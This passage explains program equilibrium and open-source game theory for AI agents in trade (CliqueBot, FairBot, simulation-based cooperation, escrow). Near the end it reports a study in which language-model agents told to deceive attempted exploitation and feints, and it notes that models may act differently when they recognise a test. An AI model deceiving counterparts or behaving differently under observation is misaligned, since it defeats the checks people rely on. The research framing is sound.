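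CliqueBot uses the other program's text only to check whether it is the same, so comparing hashes works just as well. The proof then needs one more assumption. A player could gain by submitting a different program with the same hash, which would defect against a cooperating CliqueBot and collect $4. The hash function's collision resistance rules this out. (CliqueBot can't store its own hash, because writing it into the file would change the hash, but the machine can read it from the attestation report.)

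The 64-digit hash is enough here because each player already knows what the hashed file does after a match. The players also need attestation to show that the submitted program is the one that runs and that its output decides the action.

A CliqueBot cooperates with very few programs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two copies will defect if one contains an added comment, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Oesterheld mentions that an extra space would have the same effect, as would writing the rule as "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate". Barasz and colleagues consider giving the program a list of acceptable texts, but somebody then has to decide in advance which programs belong on it. If the players can talk beforehand, the simplest remedy is for one to send the other the exact text to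 use.

Tennenholtz extends the idea to other games by telling each program which player it represents, so identical programs can take different actions. In a trade, both sides could submit the same few lines of code, which check that the two programs match and then pay if they represent the buyer or ship if they represent the supplier.

### From equal programs to equal weights

Suppose the buyer's agent and the supplier's agent both run Gemma 4 31B, and their hashes match. The buyer's agent might reason that the supplier's agent will make the same choice it does, so if it cooperates, the other will too. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality". Barasz and colleagues quote J. V. Howard's comparison to two good students who must get the same answer when given the same arithmetic problem. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. The comparison also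 requires both students to have the same problem.

A network computes *f*(*w*, *x*), where *w* is the weights and *x* is the input, and a matching hash shows only that two agents have the same *w*. Their inputs usually differ, since a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent each have instructions from the party they represent. For the two to make the same choice, several things besides the weights have to match.

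| What must match besides the weights | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The instructions, including whose interests the agent serves | One prompt asks for reliable trade and the other for as much cash as possible by Friday |
| Scaffold, tools, adapter and filters | The same decision leads to different actions |
| Memory and the conversation as each agent sees it | One agent has read a warning that the other hasn't |
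| Random numbers and rounding | The agents draw different tokens from the same probabilities |

Matching manifests cover most of the first two rows. The last row matters even when the two copies are identical. If each cooperates with probability 0.9 and they draw random numbers independently, both cooperate 81% of the time, and exactly one defects 18% of the time.

In a trade, the two agents have different roles, because one decides whether to pay and the other decides whether to ship. A model that always pays as a buyer may not always ship as a supplier, so somebody has to test it in both roles.

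If the game is symmetric and everything in the table matches, though, the two agents make the same choice and neither can exploit the other. They may still both defect. Two copies of a model that always defects have equal hashes and get $1 each. CliqueBots get $3 each because a programmer wrote "cooperate" into the rule for a match, and a network has no such rule unless training or a prompt gives it one. An operator could write one in the prompt, such as "if the other side's manifest has the same hash as yours, keep the agreement", but someone would still have to test whether the model obeys it.

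### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues looked for a program that could cooperate with programs other than exact copies of itself. Their FairBot searches for a proof, in a formal system of arithmetic, that its counterpart will cooperate with it. It cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

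Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof that the other will cooperate, which looks circular. Let *F* be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates" and *G* the statement "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of *F*. So if *F* has a proof, *G* is true. In the same way, if *G* has a proof, *F* is true.
2. A proof of "*F* and *G*" would contain a proof of each, so if "*F* and *G*" has a proof, it is true.
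3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, applies to any statement *S*. If the system can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*.
4. Step 2 has this form, with "*F* and *G*" as *S*. The system can therefore prove that both FairBots cooperate, and each of them finds the proof it needs.

The argument doesn't require the same text on both sides, so the two FairBots can even be in different programming languages.

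Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that give up after checking every possible proof of up to *k* characters. One of these, DUPOC, defects unless it finds a proof that the other program cooperates. For large enough *k*, two copies of DUPOC cooperate. The researchers asked roughly 100 computer science students and faculty to guess this outcome, and around 95% expected defection. Another program, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Two copies of CUPOD defect, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC, because for them the self-fulfilling proof is a proof of defection.

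Searching for a proof by checking every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues note that the order doesn't affect the result, so two programs that try the known proof first would finish in a fraction of a second.

This approach needs the counterpart's whole program, an exact definition of cooperation and a proof short enough to find. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. A search with a length limit always ends, so Rice's theorem isn't the obstacle, but the search would end without a proof. DUPOC would therefore defect against a model like Gemma even if the model always cooperated, and CUPOD would cooperate with the model even if it always defected, so the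 weights would not affect either decision.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also run its counterpart to see what it does. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

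When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one program cooperates outright. Each program above it in the chain copies that choice, so both original programs cooperate. The average number of simulations is (1 − *ε*)/*ε*, or 19 when *ε* is 5%.

To see whether a player could gain by switching, suppose the player submits a program that cooperates with probability *c*. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*c*. The player gets $1 from defecting and $3 when the other program cooperates, so the expected payoff is

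(1 − *c*) + 3(*ε* + (1 − *ε*)*c*),

which is 1.15 + 1.85*c* when *ε* is 5%. It rises from $1.15 for a program that always defects to $3 for one that always cooperates, so switching doesn't pay.

With three players, each program has two others to simulate. Each simulation starts 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 more on average, so the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. A program's depth is how many numbers come before the first one below *ε*. When a program simulates the others, it removes numbers from the start of the sequence, so the simulated programs have a smaller depth. At depth zero, a program acts without simulating anyone.

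Simulation does not require understanding the counterpart, so it can work on a neural network. But the reader must be able to run the network, which needs the weights, the rest of the configuration, the memory and suitable hardware. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also mentions that simulation can take a long time. If one negotiation between two agents takes a minute, the 19 simulations take 19 minutes on average, and in about 5% of games they take an hour or more.

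The simulations of a network are also inexact, and small errors add up along the chain. Suppose each agent should copy the simulated choice, but in 2% of the cases where it should cooperate, it defects because of an unlucky draw or a misreading. The probability *c* that an agent cooperates then satisfies

*c* = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.98 × *c*,

which gives *c* ≈ 0.72. An error rate of 2% has reduced cooperation from 100% to 72%. Raising *ε* to 30% shortens the chain and restores cooperation to about 96%, but a program that always defects would then receive $3 in 30% of its games. The calculation also assumes that the agents behave in a simulation as they do in a real game, which is doubtful for models that recognize tests.

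### Identifying a program without predicting it

The buyer usually knows something about the supplier's agent but can't read it like a short program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines games for such cases. Each program receives a belief instead of the other program's text. The belief assigns a probability to every program the other player might have submitted. A transparency map *τ* determines this belief. If one player submits program *A*, the other player's program receives *τ*(*A*). With full transparency, *τ*(*A*) assigns probability 1 to *A*, and with no transparency, *τ*(*A*) is the same for every *A*.

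In these terms, a hash of Gemma's weights leaves the buyer with a belief spread over every agent that somebody could build on Gemma. The supplier then has what Duclaux and colleagues call undetectable deviations. Just by editing the prompt, it can switch to a program that takes whatever action it prefers without changing the buyer's belief. If the hash covers the whole manifest and the buyer has every file on it, the buyer assigns probability 1 to a single program.

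Even then, the buyer may be unable to predict what the program will do. For example, an agent might hash the order number, then hash the result, and so on 100 billion times. It ships the order if the final hash starts with an even digit (counting a, c and e as even) and otherwise keeps the money without shipping. Anyone can read this program in a few seconds, but running it at 10 million hashes per second takes almost three hours, and nobody knows a shortcut. A buyer with a minute to decide knows exactly which program it faces but can only guess whether it will ship, so *p* is 50%.

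A reader with limited computing power can therefore have a belief about which program is running without being able to predict what it will do. Gemma's case is different because the buyer can run the network quickly, but doesn't know in advance every text and random draw to run it on.

### Could AI systems rely on each other's source code?

People on internet forums have discussed for years whether advanced AI systems could cooperate by inspecting each other's source code. Marcellino objects that this "source code" is likely to be a neural network, so proving things about it may take too much computation. One person replied that they doubted this would still be true of superintelligent systems that have gone through many rounds of rapid self-improvement. The objection applies to current models, but it would be much weaker for superintelligent systems that consisted of readable code or could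 prove much more about networks than anyone can today.

Attestation can prove which code a machine is running, if the hardware is sound. But it doesn't show that the machine's owner runs nothing else. The supplier's attested agent could be honest while a second program, on another machine, cancels the shipments. One suggestion is to give the other side a hard calculation that uses up its spare computing power, but this requires knowing how much computing power the other side has.

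A more promising proposal is for the two sides to build a third agent together. They agree on its design, watch its construction in a neutral place, and transfer their resources to it, so neither has to trust the other's original code. Critics reply that both sides still have to understand the new agent, and that one of them might secretly hold back some of its resources. These objections are serious if the new agent is a large network that controls everything the two sides own, but much less so if it is a ten-line program that controls a single payment.

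### Letting the model submit a short program

A language model can write a program like this to act for it, so the other side can read the program instead of the model's opaque weights. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* because one network can't make sense of another's weights, whereas a language model can read source code and estimate what it does. In their method, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to do better against another player's fixed program, using the payoffs and software test results as feedback. They report that the method solved several simple coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together on a grid.

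In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models read such programs. They took 239 programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It scored 88.0% when the researchers removed the comments and informative class names, and 84.2% when they replaced every name with a meaningless string. Programs that use random numbers were harder for models to judge.

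These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Still, 88% accuracy would be too low for a buyer who needs more than 90% and has no other evidence. With a short program, the buyer can easily get other evidence. The researchers found the correct answers by running each program for ten rounds, and a buyer can check a program completely by hand if it has only a few branches.

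In the second part of the study, language models wrote programs to play against each other. In each of a match's ten stages, each agent wrote a Python program, and the two programs could read each other while they played ten rounds. Before writing the next program, each agent saw its opponent's last one and the results. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains a point for each coin of its own color and loses two whenever the opponent takes one of those coins.

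Each agent had one of three instructions: maximize your payoff, maximize it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or use deception where it helps. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents. Cooperative agents relied mostly on countermeasures and were the main ones to imitate their opponents directly.

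All the agents in these matches ran on the same model, Kimi K2, so their weight hashes would have matched every time. Whether an agent set out to cooperate or to deceive depended on its instructions. An opponent could check the submitted programs. But the experiment covered one model, two games and ten runs per pairing, so it doesn't show that deception in code generally fails.

Even when a program's code is readable, a careless reader can misjudge what the program will do. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs checked their opponent's code for particular words before cooperating, and the winning program contained those words but defected anyway.

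### An escrow rule for 400 units

The buyer and the supplier can use a short program to hold the payment. Suppose the price is 90, the goods are worth 100 to the buyer, and they cost the supplier 80. If the buyer pays first, the supplier earns 10 by shipping and 90 by keeping the money. The agents instead agree on an escrow program with four rules:

1. Start only if both sides have signed a text with the same hash as this one.
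2. Take 90 from the buyer and hold it.
3. If the carrier confirms by Friday that it has delivered 400 units, pay the supplier.
4. Otherwise, return the 90 to the buyer on Saturday.

The first rule works like CliqueBot. The agents can avoid a mismatch over a stray space by sending each other the text before they sign. If the rules work as written, the supplier earns 10 by shipping, the buyer gains 10 by taking part, and either one gets nothing by backing out. Neither side can gain by deviating alone, whatever networks their agents run on.

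The buyer needs to know that the program holding the money is the one it has read, and a hash and an attestation can show this. It doesn't need the hash of the supplier's model, although a high *p* still makes the deal more likely to go through.

The carrier's confirmation could be wrong or forged. Let *e* be the chance that a supplier that doesn't ship gets paid anyway. The deal is then worth

10*p* − 90*e*(1 − *p*)

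to the buyer on average. If *e* is 1%, this is positive whenever *p* is above about 8%, compared with 90% without escrow. A buyer who could lose 9,990 would still need *p* to be above 91% at the same *e*, but only above about 9% if *e* were 0.01%. For large deals, the buyer may therefore gain more from checking the carrier than from another audit of the model. The check has to include the contents of the delivery, because a program that counts only boxes would pay for 400 empty ones.
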